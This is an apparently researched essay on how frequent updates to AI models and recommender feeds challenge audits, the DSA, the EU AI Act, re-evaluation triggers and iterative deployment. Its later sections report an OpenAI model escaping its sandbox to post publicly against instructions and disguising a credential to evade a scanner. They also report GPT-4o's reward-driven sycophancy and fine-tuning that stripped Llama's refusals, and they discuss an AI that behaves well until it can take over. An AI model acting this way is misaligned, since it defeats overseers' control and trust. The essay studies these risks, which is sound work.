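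| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Only the changes for the moon landing and vaccines were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. The average over all topics hardly changed (from −0.07 to −0.04). Someone still relying on the 2019 audit would have been about right on average but badly wrong about vaccines, where the share of debunking videos in the top recommendation had fallen from 77% to 19%.

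The audit couldn't establish how much of this came from YouTube's algorithm. The covid pandemic had produced many new videos about vaccines, and searches for chemtrails now returned a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new content explains most of the changes. The two teams' methods also differed somewhat, for example in how many videos the accounts watched.

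A later crowdsourced audit, *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), looked at false claims about the 2020 US election. YouTube had largely removed them from its search results, but people who started from a video supporting such claims could still reach a few more through its recommendations. Because the audit covered a different topic, it doesn't show that the problems of 2021 had gone away.

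An audit's findings changed more clearly on TikTok. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after one of them. That audit had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but in the new one, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The overlap between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also fallen from 35% to about 10%.

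Even in this comparison, the apparent decline in the influence of following could be partly due to a fault in TikTok's web version. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, so the recommender may have ignored them.

Repeating the audits took about nine person-months. Parts of the original code were missing, and TikTok kept changing its web pages and banned some of the accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that YouTube has also become harder to audit, because its API no longer offers the functions that many audits used. Results also take a long time to appear. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) reports on more than 12,000 automated browsing sessions run during the 2022 French presidential campaign, four years and many updates before the paper appeared.

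These repeat audits show that some findings had changed after two to four years, but they don't establish how long an audit finding stays valid. A finding could have stopped being true within a week of the original audit without anyone knowing.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and researchers rights that most of these auditors lacked. Its strictest rules cover platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

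- Articles 34 and 35 require the platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health and minors. They must do this at least once a year, and before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, which the platform pays for.
- Articles 27 and 38 require them to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.
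- Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works, and lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data on systemic risks.

A platform that copies new parameters to its servers every minute does so more than 500,000 times between annual audits. An auditor can check whether the company keeps holdouts, logs its changes and acts on alarms, but can't vouch for each state of the model. The duty to reassess before a risky launch helps with large changes, but a feed may get slightly worse each week without any single launch being big enough to trigger a reassessment.

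Auditors would learn more from source code, though perhaps less than they hope. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined about 615,000 lines of code that the social network X had published voluntarily. They traced each decision back from the finished timeline to the data and models behind it, and found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

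For a system that changes, the missing settings matter most. The published code multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, for example, but X can override that number on its own servers. An auditor who reads the code learns that the adjustment exists, but not how large it was last month or is today. The release also contained code from 2023 that the current system no longer uses. If the auditors hadn't checked for this, they would have counted 36 references to settings in that code as further gaps. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code.

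In 2025 X began using its language model Grok to moderate, annotate and rank posts, without publishing the model's prompts or weights. A silent update to Grok could therefore change X's feed even if the code around it stayed the same. Meta has said it is also merging language models with its recommender systems.

The audits of 2025 and 2026 could show how X had built its system at the time of one release and how TikTok treated certain accounts over two months, but neither provided a continuous record of change. Under the DSA, regulators or vetted researchers could compile such a record if they obtained dated logs of ranking changes and results from holdout groups, although the Act doesn't specifically mention source code among the data that researchers can request.

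### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face the same problem as feed operators when they judge a change to a model or its system prompt on only a week of user data. The A/B test of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update may have been misleading in the same way as Facebook's first month without the quality signals. A holdout group kept for a year could show whether users tire of less obvious changes.

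In other ways, feeds are easier to supervise than chatbots. Operators optimise feeds mainly for engagement, which they can measure within seconds and compare across years. A chatbot writes code, gives medical advice and comforts people, and no single number measures how well it does all of these. A feed also chooses among existing posts, so if fact-checkers label a post false, the operator can count everyone who sees it. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so somebody has to judge each one separately.

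Language models also have less need for minute-by-minute retraining, if Liu and colleagues are right that language changes slowly. A good explanation of fractions will still be good next month, whereas someone's taste in videos may change overnight. Chatbot providers could therefore update less often than feed operators without losing much quality. They would still need fresh information about fast-changing topics such as news and software, but a model can also get that from a search tool.

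Feeds and chatbots also differ in their most serious failures. A feed mostly does harm through small effects on very many people, which large experiments are good at measuring. A chatbot can do this too, but it could also help one person make a weapon. Large holdouts can detect changes even in fairly rare failures. If 1% of a chatbot's 500 million weekly users stayed on an old version and had ten conversations each a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 50 times a week. If an equally large group on the new version had 75 such failures in a week, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But holdouts work only if the provider can recognise the failures, and they count failures only after they have happened, so the provider still needs to test for the gravest ones before release.

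## Rules for when an updated model must be evaluated again

A provider that updates a system every week can't repeat its most expensive safety tests every week. Laws and company policies therefore need a *trigger*, an event that requires a new evaluation. A long series of small updates could get past any of the triggers now in use or under discussion.

| Trigger | How small updates could get past it |
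|---|---|
| A new model name | The provider keeps the old name, as OpenAI did through five updates to GPT-4o |
| Added training compute | Each update uses little compute, and nobody adds up the total |
| A measured rise in capability | Each rise is too small to measure, or the update weakens refusals without adding capability |
| A "substantial" modification | No single update is substantial |
| A fixed interval | The system changes hundreds of times between two evaluations |
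| Departure from a pre-approved plan | The plan measures each update against the previous one, so its limits move with the system |

### One model from pre-training to retirement

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots, and *high-risk systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that the result of such changes is "never a new model". If OpenAI built all its GPT-4o updates on the same pre-trained base, they were one model under this definition. Two models that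 share a base also count as one, even if they have different names.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties last as long as the model does. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks continuously. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before "key decisions" in the model's life, but it doesn't say whether releasing a new checkpoint is a key decision.

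The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can follow to show that they comply, treats evaluations as integral to "the entire model lifecycle". Signatories promise to update a model's safety report if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for example because post-training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. For their most capable models, they also promise to update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. At Cursor's pace of four or five checkpoints a day, a provider would produce more than 700 in six months. A slow decline ought to trigger an earlier report update, because the duty doesn't depend on the size of any one change. But to notice the decline, the provider needs a fixed reference version to compare against.

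Providers must also keep their technical documentation up to date. The current edition describes the model as it is now, so anyone who wants to know which state of the model an old test covered also needs the earlier editions. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that AI laws assume people can identify the system a document describes.

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

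### Counting compute

Different rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must have used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. A company that does become a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

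Repeated updates complicate the test. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on the open model Kimi K2.5. If each round of online training used 0.1% of Kimi's original training compute and Cursor ran five rounds a day, the total would pass the one-third threshold after 67 days, even though each round would be far below it. The passage that sets the threshold uses the singular "the modification" and includes no rule on whether to add the rounds together.

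Compute is also a poor measure of how an update affects safety. Guo and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to answer most harmful requests by training it on 100 harmless examples, repeated five times. If the examples averaged 100 tokens each, this training used 50,000 tokens, compared with about 15 trillion in Meta's original training. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training data, so this update used about one hundred-millionth of the compute threshold.

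In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at behaviour instead. They argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest comparing the two models' scores across a range of capabilities, or their answers to individual questions, and leave policymakers to decide how much difference makes a new model. This method would have detected the change in Llama, provided that the questions included harmful requests. The drawback is that the comparison itself requires extensive testing of the altered model. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also suggest indicators that are easier to check, such as the method of fine-tuning and the amount of data, but experiments would first have to show that these predict changes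 in behaviour.

### What makes a modification substantial

High-risk systems have a clearer starting point, the *conformity assessment* that the provider carries out before release. It checks a system with a stated purpose against the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment. The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

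CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, tries the definition on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify:

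- The retailer regularly retrains the software on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy across demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights through a settings page that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the software with a newer one.

Whether an updated model must be evaluated again depends largely on which later changes the first assessment covered. Vendors can therefore choose a broad first assessment, which covers more of these changes, or a narrow one, which leaves more of the work for later.

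Yearly retraining could produce cumulative drift, for example by making the software slightly less accurate for older applicants each time. The Act gives regulators some basis for objecting, because the system as first assessed serves as the fixed reference version for comparison. But the definition refers to "a change" in the singular, and someone has to measure the cumulative drift. CERRE recommends official lists of changes that do and don't count, and numerical limits where feasible.

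The timetable also gives providers a reason to keep changes small. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Mayer Brown explains that the rules will apply to systems already in service by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore keep a system exempt for years by never changing it significantly.

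California leaves more to the developer. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. A large developer can therefore set a lenient standard, but it must publish that standard, and the state can seek penalties if it doesn't follow its own framework. It must also review the framework every year.

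New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also required large developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in their models' capabilities. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### The developers' own triggers

Before these laws, the main AI companies had set their own triggers for evaluating a model again. The early triggers used *effective compute*, which is the compute used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a better method needs half the compute to get the same result, the same amount of compute counts as twice as much.

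| Policy | When the company planned to evaluate again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every twofold rise in effective compute, or a major breakthrough in method |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or 6 months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

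Whether an update reaches these multiples depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose that each update raises effective compute by 10%. A company that compares each version with the one before will never see a fourfold rise, but one that compares it with the last fully evaluated version will see it at the fifteenth update (1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2). Anthropic's 2024 policy used the last fully evaluated model. Its six-month rule also covered gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable with very little extra compute.

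In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework, replacing its multiple with a description that covers new frontier models, significant changes in how it deploys an existing one, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. This is closer to what matters, but the company has to test an update to discover an unexpected gain. Outsiders could easily miss such a gain, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview show.

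Anthropic's policy of February 2026 relies on periodic Risk Reports. These are due on a schedule, even if each update is small, and a report on everything a company has deployed can account for changes that wouldn't be apparent from any single release. But a faulty update released the day after one report may be in use for months before the next.

These policies concern severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The April 2025 GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered any of them, because it made the model more sycophantic rather than more capable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, also focuses on catastrophic risks, though it has a separate section on updating model reports.

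### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have the most developed alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the maker can sell the changed version. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

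The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks the maker for a plan that describes the changes it intends to make. The plan should explain how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, including the results it must achieve. It should also assess the risks and benefits of each change and of all the changes together. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests may need a new application.

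One of CERRE's hospital examples can show how such a plan works and where it falls short. "System A" estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of an operation. Suppose its plan contains the following (the numbers are invented).

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Allowed change | Recalibrating the model on newer patient records, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Test | 50,000 patients whose records the maker has never used for training |
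| Limits | Predicted deaths within 10% of actual deaths overall, and within 20% in every age group |
| Release | Notice to hospitals, with the old version kept for rollback |

If 1,000 of the test patients died, and the old version predicted 1,090 deaths and the new one 1,020, the update passes. The maker can release it without asking the FDA, and can repeat this every month. Small errors can't add up, because each version's predictions are compared with actual deaths and must meet the same limits. A plan that only required each version to be nearly as good as the last would allow the drift that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations.

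But System A's score also feeds into "System C", another company's product, which monitors patients on the ward after surgery and sets stricter alarms for those at high risk. If its cut-off were a risk of 5%, a patient whom the old System A rated at 6% and the updated one rates at 4% would lose the stricter alarms, and System C would wait longer before calling a nurse. System A has become more accurate and kept to its plan, and System C has not changed, but the combination may be less safe. CERRE uses the case to show that judging each system by itself can miss such risks.

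### Whether a chatbot could have such a plan

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered the idea for general-purpose models, including ones that learn from users. A provider could work out in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and make sure the model would still comply even after the largest such change. They knew of no method for doing this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a partial method, but only for small networks and average behaviour.

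A separate obstacle is that general-purpose systems have no defined purpose. System A, by contrast, does one job, and hospitals eventually learn whether its predictions were right. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 might change this for some products. According to Mayer Brown, the guidance classes a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without excluding high-risk uses. A chatbot provider can avoid this by excluding those uses in its terms, and the product then still has no assessed baseline.

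A narrower plan seems feasible. A developer could list the kinds of training data, reward signals and tools that routine updates may use. It could also test every updated model on a fixed set of dangerous requests and require its refusal rate to stay within one percentage point of an archived version's. An update that used anything outside the list or failed the test would trigger a full evaluation. Cursor already runs regression tests on every checkpoint, but it hasn't published limits that an outsider could hold it to.

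The list of permitted changes may be more useful than the tests. A plan written in early 2025 probably would not have set a limit on flattery. But if the plan had permitted only the existing reward signals, the April update to GPT-4o would have needed a full evaluation, because it added a new one. That evaluation might still have missed the flattery, but the testers who thought the model felt slightly off would have had a stronger case for delay.

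Providers could also try to avoid a plan by calling each update a test. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE finds it unclear how this applies to an A/B test that sends some of a chatbot's users to an unreleased model. Providers of high-risk systems have a regulated procedure for tests on real users, but there seems to be no equivalent for general-purpose models.

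### Regulating models, developers or uses

All of these triggers rely on a provider deciding when a system changes. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that models that learn in use could be "the nail in the coffin" of regulation that targets individual models. The EU and California use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny, but compute used before release is less informative about a model that keeps gaining abilities afterwards, and so is an audit done before release. If every user's copy learns different things, there will be at least as many models as users.

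Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, accepts that this is speculative. Most products still learn by storing notes rather than changing weights, and that may be harmless. But notes can also weaken refusals, as in Barez's example of CodeBot, so some of the problem could arise without any advance in training.

One option is to regulate developers rather than individual models. Under *entity-based regulation*, a company's duties would depend on what kind of developer it is, and regulators would examine its testing, security and internal decisions. This suits frequent updates, because an inspector can ask how a company approves changes without determining how many distinct models it has. California already does this in part by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework.

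Wilf-Townsend thinks that letting models learn while in use would weaken this approach as well. Today the developer both understands and controls the model. If users' work changes the model, some of that control passes to people who know much less about it. This problem seems most serious for copies that run on users' own computers. A developer that hosts every copy can still limit what the copies learn, monitor them and reset them, and regulators could require this. He warns that monitoring individual copies would raise privacy concerns.

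Regulating how a model is used avoids the question of which version someone had. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose software gradually learns to discriminate by race. The original developer had prevented this, a second company had adapted the model for insurers, and the agent never intended it. A law against discrimination in insurance applies however the weights changed, and gives the regulator a reason to check the software's decisions. The law still leaves a dispute about who should pay, since the agent caused the change but was the least able to foresee it.

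Use-based rules also work only if somebody has chosen the use. CERRE describes a general-purpose assistant that gains the ability to plan and use tools, then starts contributing to high-risk work that nobody assigned. The AI Act makes a company responsible for a high-risk system if the company changes a product's purpose, but here nobody has changed it. For the gravest misuse, such as building a weapon, penalties for the user come too late and may not deter someone who expects to escape or has nothing to lose. Regulators who want to prevent that harm still need someone to test what the model can do, and to repeat the test when the model changes.

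## Whether small, frequent updates make alignment easier to correct

Frequent updates are a problem for regulators because no single update may seem important enough to need a new evaluation. Some developers, however, see them as a safety advantage. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do any mental work as well as a person) arriving in one leap. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*.

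OpenAI was writing mainly about successive models, but the same reasoning could apply to updates every few hours. It has four premises:

1. A small update can introduce only a small fault.
2. A fault in a small update is easy to trace.
3. The developer can reverse the update.
4. More updates give developers more chances to correct faults before AI becomes powerful enough for a fault to be catastrophic.

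### How much a small update can break

An update that takes little work can have a large effect. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, but wrote afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Two sentences setting word limits in Claude Code's system prompt made it worse at programming.

Training can also do damage quickly. Bakman and colleagues proved that one training step can bring out misbehaviour that no question to the old model could have revealed. Their deliberately fragile Llama model remained much less safe than before the first step, even after hundreds of further steps of training on harmless instructions.

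In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that one extra step would suddenly misalign a model, unless it broke the model so badly that everyone noticed. The ordinary models in Bakman and colleagues' experiment hardly changed after one step, which supports his view.

A model trained on bad data usually learns most of the task before it becomes broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, on average, 93% of the learning on the coding task happened before the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that security flaws in a model's code became more common than normal slightly before other misbehaviour did, so a developer who tests intermediate checkpoints might get an early warning.

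A small training step probably does little damage in most cases, but even a small edit to the harness can do a lot. A single bug, for example, made Claude Code keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

### Updates shipped before anyone notices

How easily a developer can trace a fault depends partly on how many updates it ships before anyone notices:

updates per detection delay = time until someone notices the fault / time between updates.

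Cursor can release a Composer checkpoint every five hours. If a fault takes ten days (240 hours) to notice, up to 48 updates can ship in the meantime.

| Time until someone notices | Update every 5 hours | Update every week | Update every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.8 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 10 days | 48 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 3 months | 437 | 13 | 0.5 |

When the ratio is well below 1, the latest update is the most likely cause of a new problem. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and users noticed the flattery within days of the latest one, so the company knew which update to withdraw.

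A high ratio need not be a problem if the developer has archived every checkpoint. Suppose one of the 48 updates introduced a fault that persisted in every later checkpoint. The developer tests checkpoint 24. If the fault is present, one of the first 24 updates introduced it; otherwise, one of the last 24 did. The developer then tests the middle checkpoint of the remaining range and repeats the process until one update is left. Each test halves the number of possible updates, so six tests are enough for up to 64 updates (2⁶), and nine are enough for 437.

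The tests have to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of six will be.

Repeated halving also gives misleading results if the fault built up gradually. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its answers, and each of 48 updates adds half a percentage point, so the final rate is 34%. A developer who counts anything above 22% as faulty will trace the problem to update 25. But that update did no more harm than any of the other 47, and undoing its effect would lower the rate by only half a point.

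Two changes that are harmless separately may also cause harm together. Suppose that update 10 gives a chatbot more access to memories of its users, update 35 adds a reward for answers they like, and the combination makes the chatbot flatter them. Halving would correctly show that the flattery began at update 35, and the developer might remove the reward. But the memory change would remain, and could produce flattery again when combined with a later reward. Checking every pair of 48 updates would mean testing 1,128 combinations.

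OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Code's word limits caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes".

The search can also go wrong when a fault is rare. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. The developer will probably mistake faulty checkpoints for sound ones and blame a later update than the one that caused the fault. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, each test needs about 30,000 conversations, or 180,000 for all six. If the fault appears only under certain conditions, such as after an idle hour in Claude Code, the developer can recreate those conditions, but first has to work out what they are.

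### What a rollback discards

Some updates are easy to reverse individually. Anthropic could remove the word limits from Claude Code's prompt and keep its other improvements. Weight updates are harder to reverse individually, because each Composer checkpoint starts from the previous one and contains the effects of all the training before it. Nobody has a reliable way to remove the effects of one earlier update and leave the rest intact.

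If the fault came with the first of 48 updates, rolling back to the checkpoint before it would also discard the other 47. One of those might have taught the model to stop making broken tool calls, or to refuse a new kind of dangerous request. The rollback would undo those improvements, so the developer would have to choose between two faulty models. It could retrain the old checkpoint on the data it had collected since, but that data would come from the faulty versions and so would no longer be on-policy, which Jackson and colleagues say makes training harder.

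The alternative is to keep the newest model and train the fault out of it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an attempt to repair a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on secure code brought its main misalignment score, based on 44 prompts, back to normal within 35 steps. Some other kinds of misbehaviour took much longer to subside, so a developer who relied on the main score would have stopped too early.

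A rollback also can't undo what a model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then made a public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. The submission did no obvious harm, but the model could just as easily have published something more dangerous.

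### Corrections before the stakes rise

OpenAI's handling of that model is good evidence for iterative deployment. The failures had not shown up in its existing evaluations, but the company found them while only a limited group of its staff had access. It paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

OpenAI also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because actions that look acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. In one case, the model had split an access credential into two disguised pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the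 several weeks after it restored access.

These are OpenAI's own judgments, published without exact rates. They support releasing a model to a few people first, watching it closely and stopping when something goes wrong, but they don't show that releasing updates more often helps, since fixing the model required OpenAI to stop using it.

More updates may also bring the dangerous period closer. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the understanding researchers need to align an AI also lets people make it more capable. He therefore expects alignment to stay "in catch-up mode". Alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, because he thinks AI will help with alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Counting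 the corrections made so far can't settle this, because it also matters how much more dangerous the systems became in the meantime.

### Faults that nobody measures

Critics of frequent updates can argue that each one fits the model a little more closely to whatever the developer measures. Developers repair the faults that tests detect or users report, while other faults accumulate.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) analyses four kinds of training fault that ordinary measurements can miss. In one, a mistake in a reinforcement learning formula left benchmark results stable while the reward rose, as in a healthy training run. Engineers could find the mistake only by comparing the formula with its specification or checking the calculation token by token. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a slower problem in systems trained to attract clicks. Users' reactions reinforce certain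 patterns, and the next round of training strengthens them. All the monitored measures can stay stable or improve for weeks or months while the system gets worse at its real purpose.

Suppose each proposed update raises or lowers a measured score by one point, and also raises or lowers an unmeasured quality, such as honesty, by one point. The developer releases only the updates that raise the score. If fewer than half of those also raise honesty, the model becomes less honest over time.

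| Share of released updates that also raise honesty | Measured score after 100 updates | Honesty after 100 updates, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +100 | +20 |
| 50% | +100 | 0 |
| 40% | +100 | −20 |

The developer can't tell from the measured score whether honesty is improving, declining or staying the same. Frequent updates reduce honesty on average only if raising the score tends to reduce honesty, as apparently happened when OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. If the score and honesty tend to improve together, frequent updates help with both.

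Developers can reply that they keep adding measures. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o rollback, and Jackson and colleagues treat every reward hack as a bug report and use it to improve the training system. This exposes some hidden faults, but the new measures may still reflect the company's interests more than the user's. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that A/B tests and usage data show whether a system meets its operator's goals, not whether it helps users check its answers. It proposes shared standards for what companies already measure, along with measures of what users need.

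In the discussion of Barak's review, one participant complained that developers patch individual failures without fixing the underlying problem. Another warned that researchers who try to drive failure rates to zero will see any lower rate as progress. Christiano shares part of this concern. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time.

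### Two routes to the same model

Suppose two developers end the year with identical models. One made two releases, and the other produced a checkpoint every five hours, about 1,750 in total. The models are equally safe, but the developers could have learned different things during the year.

| | Two releases | 1,750 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Time each version spends with users | 6 months | 5 hours |
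| Updates released before an effect that takes 30 days appears | Usually none | 144 |
| Period to which the released versions can narrow down a sudden fault | 6 months | 5 hours |

The developer with two releases can see how using the same model for half a year affects people, including whether they become dependent on it. If the final model has a fault that arose suddenly, comparing the two releases shows only that it arose sometime during six months of training.

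The developer with 1,750 checkpoints gets much more feedback and can trace a sudden fault to one five-hour period. But no user has the same version for even a day. Someone who becomes dependent after a month has used 144 versions by then, and the developer can't easily tell which ones contributed.

Either developer could make up for much of this. The one with two releases could save checkpoints during training and run a binary search on them. Schreiber and Goldstein could see that misalignment came after most of the task learning because they had saved intermediate checkpoints, which they didn't have to release. The other developer could keep a random group of users on one checkpoint for six months, as some recommender systems do with holdout groups. Much of what a developer can learn therefore depends on what it keeps and compares, rather than on how often it releases. More frequent releases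 mainly add more varied feedback from real users, which saved checkpoints can't provide.

### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which predates most of these systems, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where, if it is misaligned, it kills everyone. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from that failure. If he is right, the number of earlier corrections could matter much less.

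Developers can't train an AI by letting it kill people and then penalising it, so they have to align it in safe conditions and hope the alignment carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at dangerous levels of capability, and others to return after an early patch has suppressed them. For example, an AI might behave well during testing because it understands that misbehaving would get it retrained.

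In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him the pretend dictator of a town. Bob would know that the townspeople could still stop him, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Developers could trick a weak AI into thinking it can take over, but that would test only an AI that is easy to fool.

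Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try but thinks developers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. He thinks alignment does not need to survive a drastic jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. OpenAI similarly argues that gradual progress lets people learn from real use, but cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

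Barak imagines a sequence of models, each slightly more capable than the last. The first serious failure could be fatal only if every earlier model with bad intentions hid them perfectly, even while it was still making mistakes at other tasks. He finds this very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures first, though he concedes that people might explain them away.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them". To illustrate their disagreement with invented numbers, suppose an AI's chance of successfully taking over the world rises by 0.1 percentage points with each checkpoint, reaching 100% after 1,000 checkpoints, or about seven months. An AI that would try as soon as it had a 10% chance would do so at checkpoint 100 and probably fail, giving people a chance to learn from the failure. An AI that waited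 for a 95% chance would pass an honest test of its behaviour at each of the first 949 checkpoints and then probably succeed, even though the steps between checkpoints were just as small.

Evidence about real systems could favour either side. OpenAI's long-running model broke rules openly and told the user in its comments that it was getting around the scanner. This supports Barak's expectation that bad behaviour will show up early. But one participant in the discussion of his review worried that AIs above some level of capability will reliably hide their intentions long before they can take over. Researchers could then study only less capable AIs, which may differ from the more capable ones in important ways.

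If AI systems eventually become able to take over, there will still be a first critical try under continuous training, when a version first has that ability. Continuous training makes neighbouring versions more alike, which helps if dangerous behaviour grows gradually, but it may also make the critical try harder to recognise. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that people won't necessarily know when it is happening. With a new checkpoint every five hours, the first dangerous version could be one that nobody examined closely. A named release can also become dangerous unnoticed, but it gives people an occasion to check.

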